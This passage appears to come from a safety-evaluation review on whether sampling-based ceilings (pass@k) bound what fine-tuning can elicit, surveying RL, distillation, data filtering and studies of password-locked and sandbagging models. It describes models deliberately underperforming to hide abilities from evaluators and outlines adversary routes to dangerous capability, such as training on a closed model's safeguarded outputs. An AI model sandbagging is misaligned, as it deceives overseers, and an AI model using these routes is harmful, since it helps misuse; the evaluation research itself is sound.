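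Training succeeded after a warm-up with partial credit, followed by a return to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%, a pattern that machine-learning researchers call grokking. More programs passed during the plateau than a graph would show. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs, so a success rate of just 0.1% would give about three successes every four steps.

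This can mislead evaluators who run a trial fine-tuning instead of relying on samples. An evaluator who stopped 300 steps after the switch would have seen a success rate below 1% and might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the jump happen sooner. One kept up to three recent successes per problem and reused them in later training, and the other showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue. Both worked, but reusing old successes slowed the final climb, and adding feedback made training less stable.

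The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND. The partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all its tests. The model had a measured pass@k of zero on both families before training, so an evaluator could not have used that result to predict which one it would master.

### Easier and related tasks

A curriculum of easier problems can replace partial credit. The model trains on problems it already solves occasionally, which raises its chance of success on the next set. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The problems in one family required programs that recognise patterns in the tape, and those in the other required programs that treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The model almost completely mastered HAS after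 training on the pattern problems, but its score stayed low after training on the number problems.

HAS is itself about finding patterns, so the intermediate step's content mattered as well as its difficulty. Someone designing a curriculum needs to know roughly what skill the target requires, and some targets may have no suitable intermediate family.

Practice that is too easy doesn't help either. In one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, a model had learned to solve for an unknown by working backwards from the result, studying problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps raised its success rate at that length from 39% to 96%, while reinforcement learning on two to five steps lowered that rate to 26%.

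Training on related tasks can sometimes teach a model a skill without any practice on the target task. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that predict the position of a bouncing ball. The training set had 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. After 300 steps with a pass-or-fail reward, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these complications, up from almost none. On single-complication problems, its scores fell from 50–75% on the easy tier to single digits on the hardest tier tested. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding conditions under which the ball's path repeats exactly.

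*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics, found much weaker transfer. After reinforcement learning, its models often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that needed both. Lifan Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball training also covered one complication at a time. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that parts of a program are easier to combine than mathematical ideas.

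### Merging steps into shortcuts

It is hard to tell whether a large model's successful answer uses a new method or one the starting model already had but sampling missed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar and checking every step it wrote.

The grammar's rules replace a short string with a single symbol, and the task is to reduce a long string to one target symbol. In pretraining, the model saw only single rule applications, in chains where strings could grow as well as shrink. The step-by-step solutions to most of the test problems would not fit within the model's 256-token limit. The two hardest groups had 16 problems each, and the pretrained model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail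 reward, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts.

It did so by merging steps. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" into "a" directly. For the first 5,000 or so training iterations, it mostly became better at the original rules. It then used merged steps more often, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered the originals. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes improved faster at first but levelled off. This method trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO instead discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes on the same problem.

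The model needed to see reductions in sequence during pretraining before it could learn to merge them. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data so that reductions rarely followed one another, the merged steps hardly developed, even in a version that kept the overall share of reductions the same.

The experiment is imperfect evidence against a ceiling because the token limit made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them with longer solutions. An evaluator worried about this could raise the limit and sample again, which would take much less compute than training.

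The same applies to a follow-up in which Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. After supervised training to remove one gate at a time, the model rarely solved circuits too long for that method, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40. All of these solutions used valid merged steps. The model also applied one type of merged step that it had never seen demonstrated or needed in training, and got it right on seven of nine circuits.

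### Tasks without an automatic grader

In all of these training runs, a computer scored the answers. On a task that only an expert can judge, giving partial credit would take a great deal of expert time. The first 100 steps of the Manufactoria run involved 76,800 programs. At ten minutes per answer, an expert would need more than six working years to grade that many, and the 450-step plateau would add nearly 29 more.

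An adversary could have another language model grade answers against a rubric, or check the stages of a task that have verifiable results. Sun and colleagues expect rubrics, step-by-step checkers and simulations to extend their method to mathematics and science, and the theory of process rewards partly supports this. But training also reinforces whatever a grader wrongly accepts, so a rubric good enough for ranking a few answers may fail after thousands of updates.

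Transfer is the mechanism that depends least on a grader for the target task, and the string experiment tested it directly. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for Countdown by supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning only to string problems that combined functions. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. It reached only about 20% when the string problems used single functions instead. A model with the string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

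This suggests that an adversary with a dangerous task that is hard to grade could teach a model the separate skills from examples, train it to combine skills on a harmless task that a computer can score, and then use it on the dangerous task. The evidence that this would work is thin. Countdown and string puzzles are short exercises with exact answers, and accuracy on Countdown with four numbers was still only about 6%. None of these studies tested transfer to long, open-ended work.

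A curriculum falls somewhere in between. An adversary can train on easier tasks that have graders and stop before the target, but in the Manufactoria experiment the final stage still used graded HAS problems. The easier stages mainly helped the training that followed, and an adversary without a grader could not run that final stage the same way.

Recombination may happen without being planned whenever the training tasks reward joining steps. But if the target task has no grader, the adversary still depends on the model already knowing the relevant parts, and on what it learns from graded tasks carrying over to the target.

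### Tool-using agents

Searching for information gives an agent another way to reach an answer it would not produce on its own. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a score for such agents called PASS@(k,T), which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to T times.

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 problems in each of three categories. The first was competition mathematics without a search tool. The second was questions comparing two things, which the agent can look up separately. The third was bridge questions, such as asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

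One version of the model was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 comparison and bridge questions, which took about 55 hours on a single GPU. Another was trained with supervised fine-tuning on one worked demonstration for each of the same questions. The table shows the results on bridge questions with up to five rounds of tool use.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.363 | 0.535 | 0.675 | 0.77 |
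| After reinforcement learning | 0.335 | 0.541 | 0.690 | 0.81 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.274 | 0.489 | 0.641 | 0.73 |

The reinforcement-learning model starts slightly behind the starting model and ends four points ahead. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning model can solve problems that the starting model cannot solve "at any sampling budget".

A four-point gap at k = 64 cannot support that. The gap comes from five problems that only the trained model solved and one that only the starting model solved. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, at least five would have gone to the trained model about 11% of the time. The mathematics category gives a sense of the noise, because neither kind of training included any mathematics. The reinforcement-learning model still gained three problems there and lost three, and the supervised model's score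 rose by five points. A copy of the reinforcement-learning model saved at step 850 scored 0.78 on bridge questions, only one point above the starting model.

The starting model's score was also still rising with more attempts. It rose by 9.5 points between 16 and 64 attempts, or nearly five points per doubling, and would reach about 0.82 at 128 attempts if that continued. Failing a single question 64 times is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%, and at 4.6% another hundred attempts would almost certainly produce a success.

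Zhai and colleagues' own explanation of how the training works is also hard to reconcile with the claim. They say it reweights strategies the starting model already had, without meaningfully adding to them. On the five questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model usually found the right first document and then made a poor second search. The second search looks like a step that the starting model does unreliably and could get right with more attempts.

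The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is better supported. Nine bridge questions were solvable only by the reinforcement-learning model and one only by the supervised model, a split that would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The comparison still rests on one training run of each kind and a single set of scripted demonstrations.

For an evaluator, the tool limit mattered more than the training did. Cutting the starting model from five rounds of tool use to one lowered its score at 64 attempts from 0.77 to 0.67, and with no searches it scored 0.03. The trained model scored 0.335 on its first attempt, so the starting model's 0.77 would have held as a ceiling on first-attempt performance by a wide margin.

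### Would a larger k have found the skill?

Sceptics can object to every experiment in this section that the starting model already had the skill and the evaluators took too few samples to find it. Lifan Yuan and colleagues concede that this objection is hard to refute, because any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts.

But if this reply is right, the ceiling loses what made it useful. Part of Yue and colleagues' case was that base models already succeed at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. On HAS, pass@128 was zero, and on the hardest grammar problems, pass@1024 was zero too. Even if the skill was there at some much larger k, the score an evaluator could practically measure was far below what training achieved.

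The number of samples per problem, k, would have to be in the thousands, and possibly many orders of magnitude larger. Suppose Sun and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of the 100 HAS test problems and all of them failed. Those 12,800 failures would put the average success rate below about 0.023%. Training that raised the rate to 100% would therefore have made success at least 4,000 times as likely.

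Giving the starting model as many attempts as the training run used could separate the two readings. The run generated about 346,000 programs during the 450-step plateau, or 466 for each training problem. If that many samples from the unchanged model included a reasonable number of correct programs, the sceptics would have a strong case. The failed run with a pass-or-fail reward is a crude version of this test. A model that gets no reward hardly changes, so each step was close to drawing another 768 samples from the starting model, and too few were correct to get training going.

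A more informative test would estimate the starting model's success rate with the rare-event methods described earlier, using the trained model as the altered copy. The weights would have to be calculated from the probability of each whole answer, not a per-token average. An estimate of one in 100,000 would mean that about 300,000 samples would have a 95% chance of including a success. That would support the sceptics and give evaluators a target for k. If the estimate were one in 10^20, more sampling would be pointless, and it would be fair to say that training had built the skill.

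Such estimates tend to be too low, so a high one would support the sceptics more strongly than a low one would count against them.

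## Fine-tuning on outside material: demonstrations, stronger models' outputs and new documents

The argument that fine-tuning can't raise a model's success rate above the starting model's pass@k assumes that someone has to find a success by sampling. It doesn't apply to an adversary who already has a correct answer, or a document containing the missing fact, and can train the model on it.

Instead, the source of the examples limits the adversary. A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would succeed as often as the teacher, however rarely the student had succeeded before. The student could also exceed the teacher's success rate. If the teacher solves a problem once in ten tries, an adversary with a grader can collect a few dozen answers, discard the wrong ones and train the student on the rest. The student may then beat the teacher on that problem, though the gain may not carry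 over to new ones.

### Distillation from a much stronger model

In their study of reinforcement learning, Yue and colleagues also tested distillation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models built on it: an instruction-tuned version, the Oat-Zero version trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made the last by fine-tuning on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model. Unlike Oat-Zero, the distilled model stayed well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation added reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

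Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found the same with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter version. Within 256 attempts per problem, it solved 21 problems (70.0%) in the 2025 AIME, while its base model solved 17 (56.7%). Another 256 attempts per problem did not raise the base model's total.

To test whether the student had gained knowledge or only a better way of reasoning, Kim and colleagues trained a student of their own on solutions by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, to problems from the MATH training set. They left out every problem that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, so that the solutions would teach nothing it didn't already know. This student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k the base model's pass@k matched and even exceeded the student's. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between one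 and four times in 256 attempts, the new student never solved seven, while DeepSeek's distilled model never solved two. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises pass@k at large k only when it brings new knowledge.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The base model could already solve 97.2% of the MATH training problems within 256 attempts, so the filter removed only about 200 of 7,500. The two students differed mainly in the rest of their training. One saw at most 30,000 solutions to problems nearly all within the base model's reach, and the other saw about 800,000 answers from a different teacher. New facts, harder problems or the larger quantity of data could each explain the difference. A safer conclusion is that a modest number of demonstrations on problems a model can already solve has much the same effect as reinforcement learning.

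Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers per problem from base, distilled and RL-trained models and grouped similar answers. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct answers and left most of the wrong ones in place, while reinforcement learning reduced both. They take this to mean that distillation teaches new solution strategies. But they measured similarity by shared strings of characters, so two wordings of one method can count as distinct answers. A model that is right more often also has more correct answers to group, which can raise its count. Their distilled models came from the same DeepSeek release that Yue and Kim and their colleagues used, so the three studies are closer to one result than to three independent ones.

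An adversary can also use a stronger model to guide the student during reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) introduces a method of this kind, *Distilled RL*, which beat ordinary reinforcement learning on both pass@1 and pass@k. A bound that holds for RLVR therefore doesn't cover everything called reinforcement learning.

### What a thousand demonstrations can do

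DeepSeek's 800,000 answers are a lot for a small group to collect. Two papers from early 2025 used only about a thousand.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The questions came from a pool of 59,000, all with Gemini's reasoning, and were chosen for difficulty and variety after removing any that either of two Qwen models could answer. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the program running it prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait". A majority vote over 64 answers from the original model did not match this, although majority voting gets much less out of 64 answers than pass@64 does.

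In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples and reached 57.1% on AIME. The example count understates the work involved, because they first filtered tens of millions of candidate problems, using several strong reasoning models to find the hardest.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested these models with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. The table shows their results for several versions of Qwen2.5-32B and for DeepSeek-R1. The model s1.1 is a successor to s1 with R1 as the teacher instead of Gemini.

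| Model | Demonstrations | One attempt | Within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 15% | 33% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 36% | 63% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56% | 78% |
| LIMO | 817 | 54% | 88% |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | 800,000 | 64% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 79% | 90% |

The starting model's pass@8 was 33%. After seven GPU-hours of training, s1 scored slightly higher than that on a single attempt. The s1.1 and LIMO models did much better, so an evaluator who had used pass@8 as a ceiling would have underestimated what fine-tuning could elicit by more than 20 points.

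But eight samples is few, and a larger number might have given a ceiling that the fine-tuned models did not exceed. One of the base models that Yue and colleagues sampled solved 23 of the same 30 problems (77%) with many more attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, but 77% is well above the 54% to 56% that the fine-tuned models scored on one attempt.

### Added ability or released ability

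Ye and colleagues argue that the examples add very little, because the model has already learned the mathematics in pretraining and a few hundred worked solutions show it how to use that knowledge by thinking at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also presents the s1 result as evidence that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. If that is right, enough sampling from the starting model should find most of what the demonstrations bring out.

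A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions used to train s1 to be correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from the answers. Sun, Zhou and colleagues varied the subject of the 1,000 examples and found that it hardly mattered. A model trained only on logic puzzles scored 55.6% on AIME, and one trained on a mix of mathematical topics scored 55.7%. Solutions to logic puzzles contain few geometry theorems, but they can demonstrate how to check a step and start again.

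The gains were also largest where it is most plausible that training released an ability the model already had. On ten problems of medium difficulty, the starting model averaged 14% and failed half of them in all eight attempts. After training on about 1,000 of R1's solutions, models averaged around 90%. A model with a success rate of up to 31% could plausibly fail eight times in a row, so the starting model may have had some chance on all ten problems. On the four hardest problems, the fine-tuned models stayed at or near zero even with much more data. R1 itself succeeded only 9% of the time on those four, and Sun, Zhou and colleagues treat its ability as an upper bound for models trained on its solutions.

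More examples mainly improved reliability. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 raised the average success rate on one attempt from 60% to 67%, while the share of problems solved within eight attempts stayed at 83%. When the experimenters split one of the harder problems into four parts, most of the failures came from one of them. The LIMO model solved that part only 25% of the time and each of the others at least 87.5% of the time, which multiplies out to 19% for the whole problem.

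Yet the results also depend on the teacher in ways we wouldn't expect if fine-tuning simply released abilities the model already had. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) trained four base models on correct solutions to the same questions, written either by R1 or by gpt-oss-120b. All four learned more from gpt-oss-120b's solutions. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference between teachers. Fine-tuning a small base model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy on new problems by less than one point, while correct answers from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning raised it by almost 12 points, to about that version's level. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) credits such gains to a habit of trying several approaches and noticing when one isn't working.

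Researchers disagree about whether a habit of this kind counts as a new ability, and the disagreement is partly about definitions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists studies on both sides and recommends pass@k at large k as the more reliable way to tell a new ability from such a habit. Nobody seems to have tested s1 or LIMO this way, by drawing a few thousand samples per problem from the starting model and checking which of the problems newly solved after fine-tuning it never solves.

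A safety evaluator can act before knowing whether demonstrations release an existing ability or add a new one. Pass@k measured before fine-tuning understates an existing ability if it uses too few samples, and may understate a new one however many it uses. The evaluator can also imitate an adversary at low cost by fine-tuning the model on a thousand public solutions to harmless problems and then measuring pass@k. OpenAI has used demonstrations in its own hacking tests. A poor result would need careful interpretation, because a model can fail to learn from good demonstrations. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that solutions very unlike a model's own reasoning can lead to superficial imitation, especially in small models, and reports that a 2-billion-parameter model struggled with one such format.

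### Knowledge the model never had

Fine-tuning on a thousand logic puzzles will not teach a model a fact that was missing from its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such gaps. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them first removed documents related to dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Their stricter filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents, without noticeably harming the models' other abilities.

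The test of what knowledge remained after filtering was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the test where they could not compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then played the adversary. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models held out for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did nothing to their scores either, but it quickly undid one of the later protections. This is what one would expect if filtering had kept the knowledge out and the other method had only covered it up. (Knowledge that a developer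 tries to remove after training is a separate problem, and a harder one for sampling.)

So knowledge was much harder to add than a style of reasoning. Around 24,000 specialist documents did less for these models than 1,000 worked solutions did for Qwen's mathematics. The comparison is loose because the models differ greatly in size and quality. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. The extra training that produced Codex used over 300 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues add that a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a better one could do.

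Putting the information in the prompt worked far better than training on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

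This recovery is less alarming than it sounds, because the test mostly measured reading comprehension. The experimenters had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. They also point out that a person with a good search tool could look the material up without the model. Looking material up is not enough for a long project, which also requires knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together.

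O'Brien and colleagues did not measure pass@k, which lucky guesses would inflate on four-option questions. But their experiment shows a gap in the usual practice of sampling without reference material, since a thousand attempts can all fail because the model lacks one fact that an adversary could paste into the prompt. Evaluators could repeat the attempts with relevant documents in the prompt, on a harmless task of the same kind, to find out whether the model lacks the fact or the skill to use it.

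Casper, O'Brien and colleagues' August 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gives a more mixed picture of filtering. Filtering seems to work when developers remove an entire scientific domain, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. Wallace and colleagues had found one implementation ineffective in gpt-oss. The review leaves open whether filtering would work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also notes, relevant to the open-book result, that human experts find answers on the web more successfully than other people do. The same may be true of models, but as far as the reviewers know, nobody has tested this directly in large ones.

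### The price of good material

Computing is a small part of the cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck, because someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run 10,000. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Truly hazardous material should also be harder to obtain than the stand-in they used. The later review, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, however, says it is unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle.

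The kind of examples needed depends on what the model is missing. If it needs only a better way of working, the examples can come from another subject and half of them can be wrong. Such data are already public. It is less clear how carefully an adversary has to choose the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 examples picked at random, or by a single criterion, scored about 30 points lower on AIME than training on their own selection, and that using all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over that selection. But Sun, Zhou and colleagues found that with R1's solutions, careful selection helped only a little and doubling the number of examples helped more.

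If the model lacks facts or practical know-how, the training examples have to be correct, and someone has to be able to check them. A teacher model can reduce the need for experts. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) tested this in a harmless field with few specialists, training a 7-billion-parameter model on other models' solutions to synthetic problems. Training on easy problems raised its average score on medium ones from 26.7% to 45.4%. But the model could already solve about a quarter of the medium problems, and the teacher models were already competent in the field. If no available model is competent in the relevant field, the adversary still needs experts or documents.

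### What the student adds to the teacher

The best argument for ignoring distillation when judging a release is that someone with a teacher good enough to demonstrate the dangerous task may not need a student. The argument is strong if the teacher is itself an open-weight model, because the adversary can run the teacher, and a weaker model trained to imitate it adds little beyond lower running costs.

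It is weaker when the teacher is a closed model. The company that runs the model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close the account, but it can do none of this to a student running on the adversary's own computers. Refusals are also not a complete defence, since Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can raise its harmful capability. A human expert has limited time, but a student trained on a few hundred of the expert's solutions could be copied and run as often as the adversary likes, provided it had really learned the skill.

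It is therefore sensible to compare what an adversary could do with everything already available with what the same adversary could do once the new weights are public. Distillation can raise the performance of a model well behind the best far above its original pass@k, but the adversary may already have access to other models that can do the work. The most capable model yet released may have no stronger teacher, in which case an adversary would mostly add material from human experts and documents, which is also the hardest for an evaluator to imitate in a test.

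## Abilities that sampling does not reveal

Fine-tuning may teach a model a new ability or bring out one it already has. The difference matters for a ceiling based on pass@k because bringing out a hidden ability may take far less training than teaching a new one. Some researchers avoid having to determine which has happened by hiding an ability in a model themselves and then testing which methods bring it out.

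Refusals, such as those of gpt-oss, are visible in the answer, but a model can also give a plausible wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is strategic. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from both refusal and ordinary failure.

### Models that need a password

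Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well on a task only if the prompt contained a password. They collected good answers to a set of problems and poor answers from a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt began and ended with the password, and to imitate the weak model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the poor examples included a wrong password, so that the model would learn to do well only with the right one.

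The password lets the experimenters measure what the model can really do, which an evaluator normally cannot know. They can then try to recover that performance without the password.

The main tests used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: programming, solving MATH problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's broad set of multiple-choice questions. On MATH, adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt did not unlock the model, and neither did two common jailbreaks. Guesses at the password worked only if they were very close to it.

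Fine-tuning worked much better. On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and this usually worked even when each branch had its own password. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them well short of their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this limitation weakens tests such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

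### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in which the only feedback was whether each answer was correct. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism, provided the locked model imitated a weak model that was good enough to succeed occasionally. It worked less well on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so poor at mathematics that the locked model rarely found a good solution. Fine-tuning first on 16 medium-quality answers helped a great deal.

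Most of these results are weaker evidence about pass@k than they seem. Greenblatt and colleagues scored one answer per problem, at temperature zero, so they did not measure how often the locked models would have succeeded over many attempts. Where reinforcement learning worked, the locked models must have been producing some correct answers, so a large sample would probably have included some.

Greenblatt and colleagues provide a much clearer counterexample with models trained to write random tokens when the password was missing. If each correct token has a chance of about one in 10,000, even a ten-token answer has a chance of only one in 10^40, and no evaluator could find it by sampling. Reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reward. Training on demonstrations still unlocked these models, though it took slightly more demonstrations than with other locks. A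 supervised fine-tuning run took about one GPU-hour, so the models had a pass@k of practically zero on an ability that took very little compute to recover.

The random tokens had to come from a fixed, uneven distribution. When every token was about equally likely, the lock worked poorly, because a slight remaining preference for the correct token was enough to produce the right answer at temperature zero. An evaluator who samples only at higher temperatures could miss an ability that sampling at temperature zero would reveal.

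### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs but not its weights. It tested these methods on password-locked models and on a harder kind that also used circuit breaking. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that steering failed in that study, while prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, although only fine-tuning worked for programming.

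Le and colleagues then found that a different form of steering can unlock ordinary password-locked models. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered well and when it underperformed, and used the difference to define a scale. One locked model was at −28 on this scale without the password and at +68 with it. As they moved the model up the scale, its accuracy stayed low until about +31 and then rose steeply. Setting the model to its unlocked value recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but setting it to zero, a common form of steering, recovered only 26% because zero is below this threshold.

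This matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Le and colleagues also tried it on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the lost accuracy. It worked on a model trained with reinforcement learning to underperform whenever the prompt suggested a test. It failed on a circuit-broken model, and a scale fitted to one type of lock did not work on another.

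The method also needs a few matched examples of the model doing well and badly. Le and colleagues could get these by using the password or by removing the cue that triggered the underperformance, but an evaluator facing an unknown lock might not have any.

The most realistic test was a game run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify those two. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises.

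Prompting misled the blue team, because Cedar improved less with new prompts than some of the honest models did. After 160 person-hours, the team had correctly classified one of the five models. The team was then allowed to train the models, and training on a single demonstration of each task it tried raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score. Analysis after the game showed that one demonstration would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, while its password raised it by only 13.

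The blue team still classified only two models correctly, partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but not for setting an upper bound, which depends on how well the model can perform after training, whatever the reason for the gain.

Oak's response to other training is more worrying for an evaluator. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but demonstrations of other tasks barely changed Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped neither, although it had worked in earlier studies. Fine-tuning a model on harmless problems from another field is an easy check, but it can therefore completely miss an ability that the model hides on one kind of task.

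### Facts a model recognises but does not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) found failures that nobody had deliberately introduced in three ordinary open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

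They then trained a probe to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct, using questions that were not in the test. When the model had not produced the correct answer, they added it to the list of candidates. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required that the model give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

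Some of these cases could be luck. If a model gives only five different wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of putting the correct answer first. One example from Gekhman and colleagues, about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, had only four. The result is much more convincing when the probe had to rank the correct answer above many different wrong ones.

Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning would close the gap. *Beyond Reasoning* comes closer to testing this by applying reinforcement learning to questions that a model had got wrong in all 128 attempts. The average reward rose steadily from near zero, and training on hard-to-recall facts alone produced nearly the full gain in recall. But 128 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, so the model might have recalled many of these facts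 if sampled more times.

Sometimes changing a model's settings is enough to reveal abilities that sampling missed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The weights were the same in both cases, but pass@k was consistently higher with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, it nearly doubled at some values of k. Even when Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on the first attempt was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. An evaluator who draws 100 answers with reasoning off can therefore estimate a ceiling that the same model would exceed with reasoning on.

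In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such recall failures are. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

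These figures do not mean that sampling would miss a quarter of what the models know. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four versions of the question correctly more than half the time. A model that was right on 40% of its attempts would fail this test, but ten samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the right context can bring out a fact than that repeated sampling would fail to produce it.

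### Unlearned facts that come back

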